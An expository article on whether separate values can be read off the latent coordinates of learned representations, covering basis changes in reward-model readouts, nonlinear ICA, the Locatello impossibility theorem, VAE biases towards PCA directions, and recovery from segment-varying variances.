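# Can separate values be read off a learned representation? Non-identifiable latent coordinates and additive value functions

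## What would it mean to read a value off a latent coordinate?

A neural network turns an input, such as a chess position or a written answer, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Training on examples sets the numbers used in that arithmetic. Partway through the chain, the network has converted the input into a list of numbers called a representation, written h. Some networks output a single number that rates the input. A chess network estimates how the game will turn out, and a reward model estimates how much a person would like a chatbot's answer. Any learned function that gives a situation or an answer a single score is a value function, V.

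To explain what drives such a score, someone might split it into parts that add up to it, such as material and king safety in chess, or accuracy and politeness in a written answer. Another list, with different entries and weights, can add up to exactly the same score on every input, so a matching sum doesn't show that the parts are what the network values. Unless something about the network singles out one list, the list reflects the choices of the person who drew it up.

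### Representations, factors and readouts

A list of n numbers gives the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. These coordinates depend on the basis, which is the set of directions we measure along. For example, a surveyor can locate a tree by metres north and east of a gate, or by metres along a fence and away from it. The two methods give different numbers for the same position.

People use "latent coordinates" for the numbers that describe a point in either of two spaces, which can be confusing. One space contains the network's representations, h, which anyone with the network can print out. The other contains the latent factors, z, a few unobserved variables that statisticians often assume generated the network's input data. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard set-up,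 in which statistically independent factors pass through a mixing function to produce the observed data. For a photograph of a room, the factors might include the position of a lamp and the colour of a wall, and the mixing function turns them into pixels. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the independent factors from their observed mixtures.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes its network as having twenty layers, each of which outputs a vector of 16,384 unlabelled numbers. A value head uses the last layer's vector to estimate the expected outcome of the game, and is trained to match the results of the self-play games. To look for human concepts in these vectors, McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes, which predict a chosen quantity,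 such as the mobility of the pieces, from a weighted sum of a layer's numbers. A successful probe finds a direction that tracks mobility, but it does not show that AlphaZero's own computation decomposes the vector along that direction. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, have a simpler ending. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, set out the usual recipe. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that a rater preferred, and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The score itself is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the representation's components:

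V = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here n is 2,048 for a reward model built on Google's Gemma-2B and 4,096 for one built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

A value function is additive in some coordinates when it equals a sum of functions, each of one coordinate: V = v₁(z₁) + v₂(z₂) + …. When the coordinates are the network's own, the components of h replace z. A linear readout is the simplest case, since each function is a straight line. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to build a "scorecard" for reward models. It notes that because the last step is linear, any additive decomposition of h gives an additive decomposition of the reward. The difficulty is that this holds for every such decomposition, so linearity alone doesn't determine which one to use.

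### One score, several lists of values

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, a for the accuracy of an answer and b for its brevity, and a readout V = 3a + b. The obvious reading is that the network values both, and values accuracy three times as much as brevity.

Now describe the same answers by the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b. Since a = (s + d)/2 and b = (s − d)/2,

V = 3(s + d)/2 + (s − d)/2 = 2s + d.

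On this reading, the network values overall quality with weight 2 and, separately, accuracy minus brevity with weight 1. Every answer still gets the same score. The table adds two more descriptions of the same function and calculates the scores of two answers under each.

| Coordinates | Formula for V | Score when a = 2, b = 1 | Score when a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3a + b | 7 | 6 |
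| s = a + b and d = a − b | 2s + d | 7 | 6 |
| s = a + b and b | 3s − 2b | 7 | 6 |
| c = 3a + b and b | c | 7 | 6 |

In the last row the network has one value instead of two, so even the number of values isn't fixed. In the row above it, brevity is the same coordinate as in the first row, but its weight has gone from +1 to −2 because the other coordinate is now s instead of a. With a held constant, one more unit of b adds 1 to the score. With s held constant, one more unit of b means one less unit of a, so the score changes by 1 − 3 = −2. A weight therefore depends on the whole list of coordinates, and a reader who looks at one coordinate alone can get even the sign wrong.

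The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Let A be an invertible n × n matrix, that is, a change of basis that someone can undo. Put h′ = Ah, and let w′ be the inverse transpose of A applied to w. Then

w′·h′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h.

In the example, A has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its inverse transpose takes the weights (3, 1) to (2, 1). A suitable choice of A can turn any nonzero list of weights into any other nonzero list, so a reader who doesn't know the basis learns almost nothing from the weights.

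Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this substitution in trained networks. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, he multiplied the hidden representation by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the next layer's weights. Every prediction stayed the same, and no output score moved by more than about 0.000015. But the cosine similarity between pairs of representations, a common measure of how similarly a network represents two inputs, shifted by 0.13 on average. A classifier trained on photographs behaved the same way, with a smaller average shift of 0.05.

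Because the network computes h and not h′, it may sometimes be right to read the coordinates it has. One reason to do so would be a privileged basis, which is one that the architecture or the training treats differently from its rotations. AlphaZero's layers are a candidate because they set every negative number to zero one coordinate at a time, an operation that gives a different result after a rotation. The final weighted sum, however, gives no reason to prefer one basis over its rotations. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, correctly stresses that a reward model fixes its own readout vector w. This determines the direction in which the score rises, but the analyst must still choose how to break h into pieces. Luo and colleagues openly treat this as a choice. They look for a "good basis" and take one from principal component analysis, a method that finds perpendicular directions along which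 data vary most.

Splitting the score by layer avoids the ambiguity. In the reward models Nadaf examines, the final representation is a running total to which every layer adds a vector, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per layer. A change of basis doesn't alter these contributions, because it transforms each added vector along with w. But the contributions correspond to places in the network, not to things anyone could value. Nadaf also warns that a layer's contribution can differ from the effect of removing that layer, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones.

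### Which changes of coordinates do harm

A quantity is identifiable up to a class of changes when the stated evidence fixes it except for changes in that class. This weaker notion is the useful one for latent coordinates, because nobody expects to recover them exactly, down to their order and units. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines latent factors as identifiable in this sense when the learned coordinates equal the true factors after some transformation from the allowed class. Its example is an electrical circuit with four factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage.

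- Reordering and rescaling: the learned coordinates are twice the temperature, minus the resistance, half the current and three times the voltage.
- Nonlinear change, one coordinate at a time: they are the hyperbolic tangent of the temperature, the cube of the resistance, the cube root of the current and the hyperbolic sine of the voltage.
- Linear mixing: every learned coordinate is a weighted sum of all four factors.

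A representation is disentangled when each learned coordinate depends on exactly one latent factor, and entangled otherwise. Some definitions are stricter. The one in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), for instance, permits only reordering, scaling and shifting the factors in its basic Gaussian case. None of these definitions allows a coordinate to mix factors. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2022) explains that equivalence up to a linear map is not enough for interpretation because the matrix can still "mix up" the factors, so the coordinates of two equivalent models need not mean the same thing. Joshi and colleagues note that one popular test of recovery, how well a linear probe predicts the true factors, cannot distinguish a perfectly separated representation from a linearly mixed one.

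These changes have different consequences for someone reading values. Reordering the list has no effect. Rescaling changes a weight and its coordinate in opposite directions. For example, measuring a in hundredths reduces its weight from 3 to 0.03, but its contribution to the score remains 3a. Rescaling therefore keeps the entries separate, but comparing weights by size means little until someone has fixed the units.

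A nonlinear change to one coordinate also keeps V additive. If we replace a with a′ = a³, the value function becomes V = 3∛a′ + b, which is still a sum of one part for accuracy and one for brevity. But the accuracy part is now a curve instead of a straight line, so a reader might conclude that the network has sharply diminishing returns to accuracy, when only the scale for measuring accuracy has changed.

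Mixing replaces the entries themselves, and the additive form gives no warning, since 2s + d is as good a sum as 3a + b. (A value function that is itself curved can lose its additive form under mixing, which makes it more informative than a linear one.)

### The total, the parts and the purpose

Three questions about a learned score are easy to confuse: whether the evidence determines the total, whether it determines the parts, and whether a part is valued for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

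Anyone with a trained network can get the total for an input by running the network on it. Preference data determine less than this, because in the formula that Luo and colleagues use, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change any of the predicted preferences.

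*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) notes that in models that turn categories into learned vectors, the vectors and the prediction layer jointly determine the predictive function, but the coordinates of the vectors need not be unique. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove how two representations must be related when their outputs agree. Suppose two networks with linear readouts give identical scores for every output on every input. If the first network's representations span all n dimensions, and both readout matrices have rank n (so that every direction in the representation affects at least one output), then one representation must be an invertible linear transformation of the other, which can still mix the coordinates.

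A language model can meet the rank condition because it scores tens of thousands of possible next words, but a reward model with a single score has a readout with only one row, so it can meet the condition only in the trivial case n = 1. Two reward models can therefore agree on every answer and still differ by more than a change of basis. For example, one might represent a and b separately and compute 3a + b at the end. The other might compute 3a + b earlier, store it as one coordinate, and use its second coordinate for something irrelevant like the font, in which case no linear map turns the second representation into the first.

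Even if everyone accepted the coordinates and material had a large positive weight in AlphaZero's score, it would not follow that AlphaZero wants material for its own sake. The value head predicts results, and extra pieces help to win games, so a good predictor will give them weight as evidence. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a drawn position that shows this focus on the result. AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that no one would play it in practice, since other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent chances to make a mistake. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer one drawing move over another.

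The formula V = 3a + b is the same whether a is the goal of training or a reliable sign of the goal. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as how the score behaves in situations where the sign does not track the goal.

### Stable coordinates and true factors

One way to check a list of parts is to train again from a different random start and see whether the same coordinates come back. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call this run-to-run stability statistical identifiability, and distinguish it from structural identifiability, which is the recovery of the factors that generated the data. Recovery is the stronger property, because if every run finds the true factors up to reordering and rescaling, the runs must also match one another up to reordering and rescaling. Runs can agree without recovering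 the true factors, as they would if a and b had generated the data but every run returned s and d.

Their measurements suggest that the representation space is more consistent across training runs than its axes are. For two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average error, as a fraction of the representation's diameter, was 0.219 with the best one-to-one matching of coordinates and 0.131 with the best linear map. For two copies of the image network ResNet-18, the errors were 0.382 and 0.175. Some of the improvement must come from a linear map being more flexible than a one-to-one matching.

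The rule that recovery requires stability holds when the number of learned coordinates matches the number of factors, but it can fail when there are more coordinates than factors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that learns to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions, or features, drawn from a large learned dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs with a dictionary of 160 directions on artificial data with 80 known features. Recovery of the known features reached 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. When the dictionary is larger than needed, several learned directions can each match the same true feature fairly well, and different runs settle on different ones.

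For real networks, we have no known set of correct features to check a learned representation against. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained from a different random start, and it leaves open whether "true" features exist. This instability is not necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 and found that the features that almost never reappeared individually still spanned much the same subspace from one run to the next.

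Even when the physics of a system is clear, it can be unclear which quantities count as its true factors. In the circuit of Joshi and colleagues, temperature determines the resistance, and Ohm's law then gives the voltage from the resistance and the current. The four quantities have only two degrees of freedom, so a learner that kept just temperature and current would lose no information. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and that the representation alone cannot determine it. Even when the factors exist and vary independently, observations cannot identify them under a general nonlinear mixing function, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999.

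## Why can data alone not single out the underlying factors?

In the linear case, a statistician can usually recover the factors. Suppose n independent factors z pass through an invertible matrix M, so that the observed data are x = Mz. The standard example is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and M holds the weights. The task is to recover each voice from the recordings alone.

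No method can recover the order or scale of the voices from the recordings, because reordering the voices along with the columns of M, or doubling a voice while halving its column, leaves the recordings unchanged. If the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian (has a bell-shaped distribution), these are the only ambiguities, so M is unique up to reordering and rescaling its columns. The usual reference for this result is Comon (1994), *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, and Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) state it precisely in *Beyond independent component analysis*. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the underlying mathematics to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

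### Why Gaussian factors are the exception

Statisticians usually begin by whitening the data, which means applying a linear map that makes the measurements uncorrelated and gives each one a variance of 1. This step uses all the information in the correlations. For two measurements, the covariance matrix has three distinct entries (two variances and one covariance) but M has four, so one unknown remains, an angle. With more measurements, whitening still leaves an unknown rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and statisticians have to use the assumption of independence to determine it.

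With Gaussian factors, independence can't settle it. The density of n independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1 is

p(z) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2),

which depends only on the distance of z from the origin. A rotation doesn't change that distance, so it doesn't change the density either. If accuracy a and brevity b are independent standard Gaussians, then the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, each divided by √2, are independent standard Gaussians too. Someone who hoped that independence would choose between the readings 3a + b and 2s + d would find that both pairs of coordinates pass the test.

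Now suppose that a and b are fair coins, each equal to +1 or −1. The sum s and the difference d are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. When s is 2, both coins are +1, so d is 0. When s is 0, the coins differ, so d is 2 or −2. Requiring independent factors therefore rules out s and d, along with every other rotation except those that only swap the coins or flip their signs.

This also suggests a way to find the correct angle. For a variable u with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth cumulant is E[u⁴] − 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for a fair coin. If we measure along a direction at angle θ, so that u = a cos θ + b sin θ, the fourth cumulant is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). It is −2 along either coin's axis, −1.25 at 30 degrees and −1 at 45 degrees. Mixing the coins brings the result closer to a Gaussian, as we would expect from the central limit theorem, so the original factors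 lie along the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. For two Gaussian factors, the fourth cumulant is 0 at every angle, so it cannot distinguish the original factors from mixtures of them.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities. When factors are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one factor each, the same additive form that a value function may have. The matrix of its second derivatives is therefore diagonal in those coordinates. If some rotated coordinates were also independent, the matrix would have to be diagonal in both sets of axes at every point. This is impossible for non-Gaussian factors, because there is always a point where the diagonal entries all differ, and a matrix with distinct diagonal entries is diagonal in only one set of perpendicular axes, up to order and sign. For a Gaussian factor, the second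 derivative of the log-density is the same everywhere. If all factors are Gaussian with equal variance, the matrix is a multiple of the identity, which is diagonal in any perpendicular axes. The proof still works when only one factor is Gaussian, because its constant second derivative can still differ from the other entries.

Full independence is a strong assumption for real factors. Ribot and colleagues study linear recovery under a weaker one, pairwise mean independence, which means that learning the value of one factor never changes the expected value of another, although it may change the spread. For example, two share prices may both swing more widely in a turbulent month without the direction of one predicting the direction of the other. Ribot and colleagues prove that this condition is enough to determine M for sufficiently general factors. They also prove that it is the weakest such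 condition. If the expected value of even one factor depends on one other factor, the cumulants of any given order no longer determine M in general. In their simulations on mean-independent data, a method that imposed full independence sometimes did worse than one that imposed only mean independence.

The words "sufficiently general" exclude some simple cases, including the two coins. The expected value of d is 0 whatever the value of s, and the expected value of s is 0 whatever the value of d. The sum and difference of two fair coins are therefore mean independent, so a statistician who assumed only mean independence could not choose between the pair a and b and the pair s and d. Ribot and colleagues give conditions that rule out such ties. For instance, it is enough that all the factors have different fourth cumulants. The two coins do not meet this condition because both have a fourth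 cumulant of −2.

### Independent coordinates from any two measurements

All of this relies on the mixing being linear. Suppose instead that x = f(z), where f can be any smooth function with an inverse. Then so many nonlinear maps turn the data into independent coordinates that finding one does not show that it has recovered the original factors z.

Take height and weight. A person's weight depends on height, but their weight percentile among people of the same height does not, because at every height a tenth of the people fall into the lowest tenth. Height and this percentile are independent variables, and together they contain the same information as height and weight. The French mathematician Georges Darmois used this construction in 1952. In symbols, it keeps the first measurement and replaces the second by its conditional distribution function:

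y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The variable y₂ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁. The same method extends to more measurements by replacing each one with its percentile among cases that have the same values for all the earlier ones.

The coordinates we get depend on which measurement we start from. Suppose accuracy a and brevity b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we measure s = a + b and b. If we start from s, the second coordinate is the percentile of b among cases with the same s. When s is 0.5, b is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so b = 0.2 has percentile 0.4. For any s up to 1, this percentile is b/s, the share of the total that comes from brevity. For s above 1, it is (1 − a)/(2 − s). If we start from b instead, the second coordinate is the percentile of s among cases with the same b. In those cases s is equally likely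 to be anywhere from b to b + 1, so its percentile is s − b, which is a.

| a | b | Starting from s: first coordinate | Starting from s: second coordinate | Starting from b: first coordinate | Starting from b: second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

One order returns the true factors, and the other returns the total and brevity's share of it. Both pairs are independent, so a test of independence cannot distinguish the true factors from the other pair. In the second pair, raising accuracy from 0.3 to 0.6 with brevity unchanged changes both coordinates. Linear ICA would have separated a from b, since the mixing in this example was linear and neither factor is Gaussian. The factors could not be singled out here because the unmixing was allowed to use nonlinear maps.

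The ambiguity goes well beyond the order of the measurements. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, we could start the construction from any smooth function of the measurements that can serve as a new first coordinate. Almost anything could then count as an "independent component" of the data. Knowing that the factors are non-Gaussian doesn't help either, because we can stretch each new coordinate separately to give it any distribution we want, including that of the true factor.

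Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen brought this to the attention of ICA researchers. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), they reported that with no limit on the mixing functions there are always infinitely many solutions, that one can write down whole families of them, and that they differ in more than trivial ways such as order and scale. Their 1999 journal paper slightly generalised Darmois's construction.

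Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that, for independent draws of x, no fixed assumption about the distribution of the factors is enough to single them out, even if independence is replaced by some other known distribution. Their argument uses Darmois's construction, which produces independent coordinates even when the original factors were dependent.

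### A rival set of factors with every coordinate mixed

The table above leaves some hope, since a researcher who tried both orders would at least have the right answer among the candidates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version that concerns the factors directly and mixes all of them at once. Their Theorem 1 starts from any two or more independent factors with a joint density. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f, each taking the range of the factors to itself, with two properties:

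- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor, in the sense that all the partial derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ are nonzero almost everywhere.

The proof builds f in four steps.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the number that has this percentile in a standard Gaussian distribution. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians.
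3. Multiply the vector of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix A with no zero entry. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so the result is again a set of independent standard Gaussians, but each one is now a mixture of all the factors.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which gives each coordinate its original distribution.

To get a suitable matrix, Locatello and colleagues choose a vector v of length 1 and set A = I − 2vvᵀ, which reflects space in the plane perpendicular to v. The diagonal entries are 1 − 2vᵢ² and the off-diagonal entries are −2vᵢvⱼ, so A has no zero entry as long as no vᵢ² is 0 or ½. Infinitely many v meet this condition, so there are infinitely many such f.

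We can work through the two-factor case by hand. Let a and b be uniform between 0 and 1, so that step 1 changes nothing, and let v₁² = 0.2 and v₂² = 0.8. Then A has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). We call the new coordinates p and q.

| a, b | After step 2 | After step 3 | p, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.84, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.6, −0.8 | 0.73, 0.21 |
| 0.98, 0.50 | 2, 0 | 1.2, −1.6 | 0.88, 0.05 |
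| 0.84, 0.84 | 1, 1 | −0.2, −1.4 | 0.42, 0.08 |

Only a changes between the second and third rows, and only b changes between the second and fourth. Both p and q change each time. Yet p and q are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, just as a and b are.

An ordinary rotation of the square of possible values would not have done this, because the corners would stick out of the original square. This is why linear ICA can separate uniform factors. The function f keeps the values within the original square by stretching it into a round Gaussian cloud, turning the cloud over and squeezing it back into a square.

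Suppose that some process draws a and b and turns them into an image. A second process could draw p and q at random, convert them to a and b by inverting f, and then make the image in the same way. The two processes produce the same images equally often, so the images contain no evidence about which pair generated them. If a learner's coordinates match a and b, they are entangled with respect to p and q. More images don't help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) makes explicit that the theorem holds even with unlimited data.

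The complicated recipe for building p and q from a and b does not make a and b the more natural pair. Applying the same four steps with the same A to p and q gives a and b back, because a reflection undoes itself when applied twice. Someone who was used to p and q would therefore regard a and b as the contrived mixtures.

Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that many generative models in use assume Gaussian latent coordinates from the outset. For these models the argument is even shorter, because Steps 1, 2 and 4 are unnecessary and the old rotation problem applies directly.

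### The scope of the theorem

Locatello and colleagues prove that unsupervised recovery is impossible in general, when nothing restricts the model or the data, but not that it must fail on a particular data set, such as a set of photographs. A learning method always has some inductive bias, which is a tendency to settle on certain solutions among those that fit equally well, and a method's bias could happen to lead to a and b. They therefore argue that the method must have a bias that picks out a definite solution, and that the data must come from a process for which that solution is correct. Images alone can't establish the second condition, since the rival process would have produced the same images.

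The theorem also concerns a learner that sees only x. Researchers have proved recovery results for learners that have more information, such as a time stamp for each observation, and for restricted mixing functions. Scores from a value function might also help a learner choose between pairs of coordinates that fit the images equally well. In the earlier example, V = 3a + b is a sum of one function of a and one of b. In the coordinates s and r = b/s, it becomes s(3 − 2r) when s is at most 1, which is not a sum of one function of s and one of r.

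### What happened in 12,000 training runs

By 2019, several groups had proposed methods for learning disentangled representations without labels. Most were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance for each of a few latent coordinates, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from a random draw with those means and variances. Training maximises

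E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the rebuilt images are accurate. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q differs more from p(z), which is normally a standard Gaussian. In an ordinary VAE, β is 1.

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods. The β-VAE raises β. AnnealedVAE gradually relaxes the limit on how much information the coordinates carry during training, in the hope that the network will learn one factor at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence among the coordinates, and the two versions of DIP-VAE penalise correlation. The researchers trained every method at 6 regularisation strengths with 50 random seeds on 7 data sets of small images, for a total of 12,600 models. They then graded each model with six published measures of disentanglement. All six measures require the true factors, which were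 available because each image was made with known settings, such as shape, size and position.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

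This would matter less if researchers could tell which runs had separated the factors well. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing settings on one data set and using them on another. When they kept the same data set and measure and changed only the seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. The figure fell to 62.6% with a new measure on the same data set, and to 59.3% with the same measure on a new data set. When both were new, it was 54.9%, only slightly better than chance.

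Some of the methods did not achieve the independence they aimed for. Stronger regularisation generally made the encoder's random draws less correlated. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and correlation among the means generally increased. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation among the means directly, was the exception.

The test favored the methods in some ways, because the factors were few, independent and uniform, as most of these methods assume and as real factors rarely are. It was also narrow. The images were mostly synthetic, every model used the same convolutional architecture with ten latent coordinates, and the researchers fixed the six strengths in advance, so a method might have done better with other settings. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version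 of the paper, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets. It reached the same conclusion about unsupervised selection and added that what qualifies as disentangled differs systematically between measures.

The experimental result doesn't follow from the theorem, although people often cite the two together. The theorem would hold even if every VAE always found a and b. The experiment showed that the biases of these six methods were too weak, or too poorly matched to the data, to produce the true factors reliably.

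### The bias built into variational autoencoders

Still, some runs did score well, which seems odd at first. A Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation, so a VAE with Gaussian latent coordinates should land on a random rotation every time. In 2019 Michal Rolínek, Dominik Zietlow and Georg Martius offered an explanation in "Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)". The accident comes from a simplification in the encoder, which outputs a separate variance for each latent coordinate and no correlations between them. Designers build it this way to keep the computation simple.

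A linear decoder shows why this matters. Let x = Wz plus noise of variance σ², with z standard Gaussian. Replacing W by WR, where R is a rotation, leaves the distribution of x unchanged, so the fit to the data gives no reason to prefer one rotation to another. But the encoder also has to describe the uncertainty about z that remains once x is known. The exact answer is a Gaussian whose inverse covariance matrix is

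Λ = I + WᵀW/σ².

An encoder without correlations can match the exact posterior only if Λ is diagonal, which requires the columns of W to be perpendicular. Otherwise the training objective falls short of its maximum by ½(Σ log Λᵢᵢ − log det Λ) per example.

Suppose the columns of W are perpendicular and the diagonal entries of Λ are 9 and 4, so the shortfall is zero. If we rotate the latent coordinates by 45 degrees, both diagonal entries become 6.5 and the off-diagonal entries become 2.5. The determinant is still 36, but the product of the diagonal entries is now 42.25, and the shortfall is about 0.08 per example. This difference is small, but nothing else in the training objective favours the rotated version, so training moves towards the perpendicular one. Among the values of W that fit the data best, those with perpendicular columns have columns along the principal directions found by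 principal component analysis. If both diagonal entries had been 9, every rotation would have left Λ unchanged and the bias would have disappeared.

Rolínek and his co-authors argued that the same pressure acts locally in nonlinear VAEs. Around each point, training pushes the decoder to make small changes to different latent coordinates alter the image in perpendicular directions. *Embrace the Gap*, a 2022 paper by Patrik Reizinger, Luigi Gresele and others, supported this argument with a proof that, as the decoder's noise shrinks, the VAE objective approaches the ordinary fit to the data plus a penalty on decoders without this property.

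A VAE therefore has a bias of the kind that Theorem 1 allows, but whether it leads to the true factors depends on the data. In the earlier example with measurements s and b, raising accuracy moves the data along (1, 0), while raising brevity moves them along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, not perpendicular, so a linear VAE would find a different pair. Gresele and colleagues propose perpendicular effects as a general assumption about mixing, arguing that the influence of one factor is not usually tuned to that of another. In the room with two speakers, this would mean that nobody arranged the speakers' positions to suit each other or the microphones.

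The standard test images may suit VAEs better than most data does. In 2021 Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius slightly altered standard data sets, keeping every generating factor but changing how much of the variation in the pixels lay in each direction. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method that wasn't a VAE did as well as before. This is good evidence that the earlier successes came from a match between the VAEs' bias and those images. It also weakens the case for trusting a VAE's coordinates on data with unknown factors, where nobody can check for such a match.

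### Labels, and the position in 2026

Locatello and colleagues mention in their commentary another proposal for choosing among trained models, which is to use stability across runs as a guide. But different runs can produce the same wrong coordinates. For example, every run of a VAE might return the principal directions.

Theorem 1 is a mathematical result that later experiments can't overturn, and work from 2025 and 2026 varies the assumptions. Ribot and colleagues look for the weakest form of independence that suffices under linear mixing. Joshi and colleagues don't assume independent factors at all, and they study an electrical circuit with four quantities related by physical laws. Nelson and colleagues found that the dependence on random seeds seen in the VAEs of 2019 also occurs in the axes of ResNet-18.

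The most direct remedy is to give the learner the factor values for some examples. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels, even imprecise ones, for roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of the examples were enough to train and identify disentangled representations on the seven data sets he considered. For a collection of 100,000 images, that is between 10 and 500 labelled examples. Labelling so few takes very little work, but someone must already know what the factors are. A person who labels answers for accuracy and brevity has already chosen a and b as the coordinates to look for, and labels for s and d would steer the learner towards those instead.

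## What extra information makes the factors recoverable?

Information much weaker than Locatello's labels can be enough to recover the factors. Suppose someone records only the period in which each observation was made, and the factors' distributions differ between periods. This record contains no factor values, but under suitable conditions it rules out every set of coordinates that mixes the factors.

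The impossibility theorem assumes that a rival set of factors has to match only one fixed distribution and that the mixing function can be any smooth function with an inverse. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, sort the known recovery results by which of these conditions they tighten. Some add structure to the distribution of the factors, and others permit fewer mixing functions.

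### Two factors whose variances change

Suppose the data in the earlier example of accuracy a and brevity b come from three periods, or segments. Within each segment, a and b are independent Gaussians with mean 0, but their variances differ between segments. The same unknown function f turns them into the observed data x in every segment. We also observe the segment number u, which is an auxiliary variable.

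| Segment u | Variance of a | Variance of b | Log-density of x, minus its value in segment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.375a² − 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.375b² − 0.69 |

The sum s and the difference d are independent in segment 0, because the two Gaussians have equal variance there. In segment 1 their correlation is 0.6, and in segment 2 it is −0.6. If the segments are equally long, the correlation in the pooled data is zero, so an analyst has to look at the segments separately to see that s and d are mixtures.

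The last column of the table also rules out nonlinear mixtures. The density of x is the density of (a, b) divided by how much f stretches space at that point. This stretching is the same in every segment, so it cancels when we subtract one segment's log-density from another's. The difference between segments 1 and 0 therefore depends only on a, and we can estimate it from x without knowing f.

An analyst would not know that segment 1 changed only a. In general both variances change, and each difference is a weighted sum of a² and b² with unknown weights. Suppose that a rival pair, a′ and b′, fits all three segments equally well, again as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and changing variances. Matching the two sets of differences gives

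a′² = αa² + βb² + c

for some constants α, β and c. The left side is never negative, so α and β can't be negative. Since a′ must also reach 0, c must be 0. If α and β were both positive, a′ would be 0 only at the single point where a and b are both 0. But a′ has to be 0 along a whole curve, with one point for each value of b′. So either α or β is 0, and a′ is a multiple of a or of b. The three segments determine the factors up to order, sign and scale.

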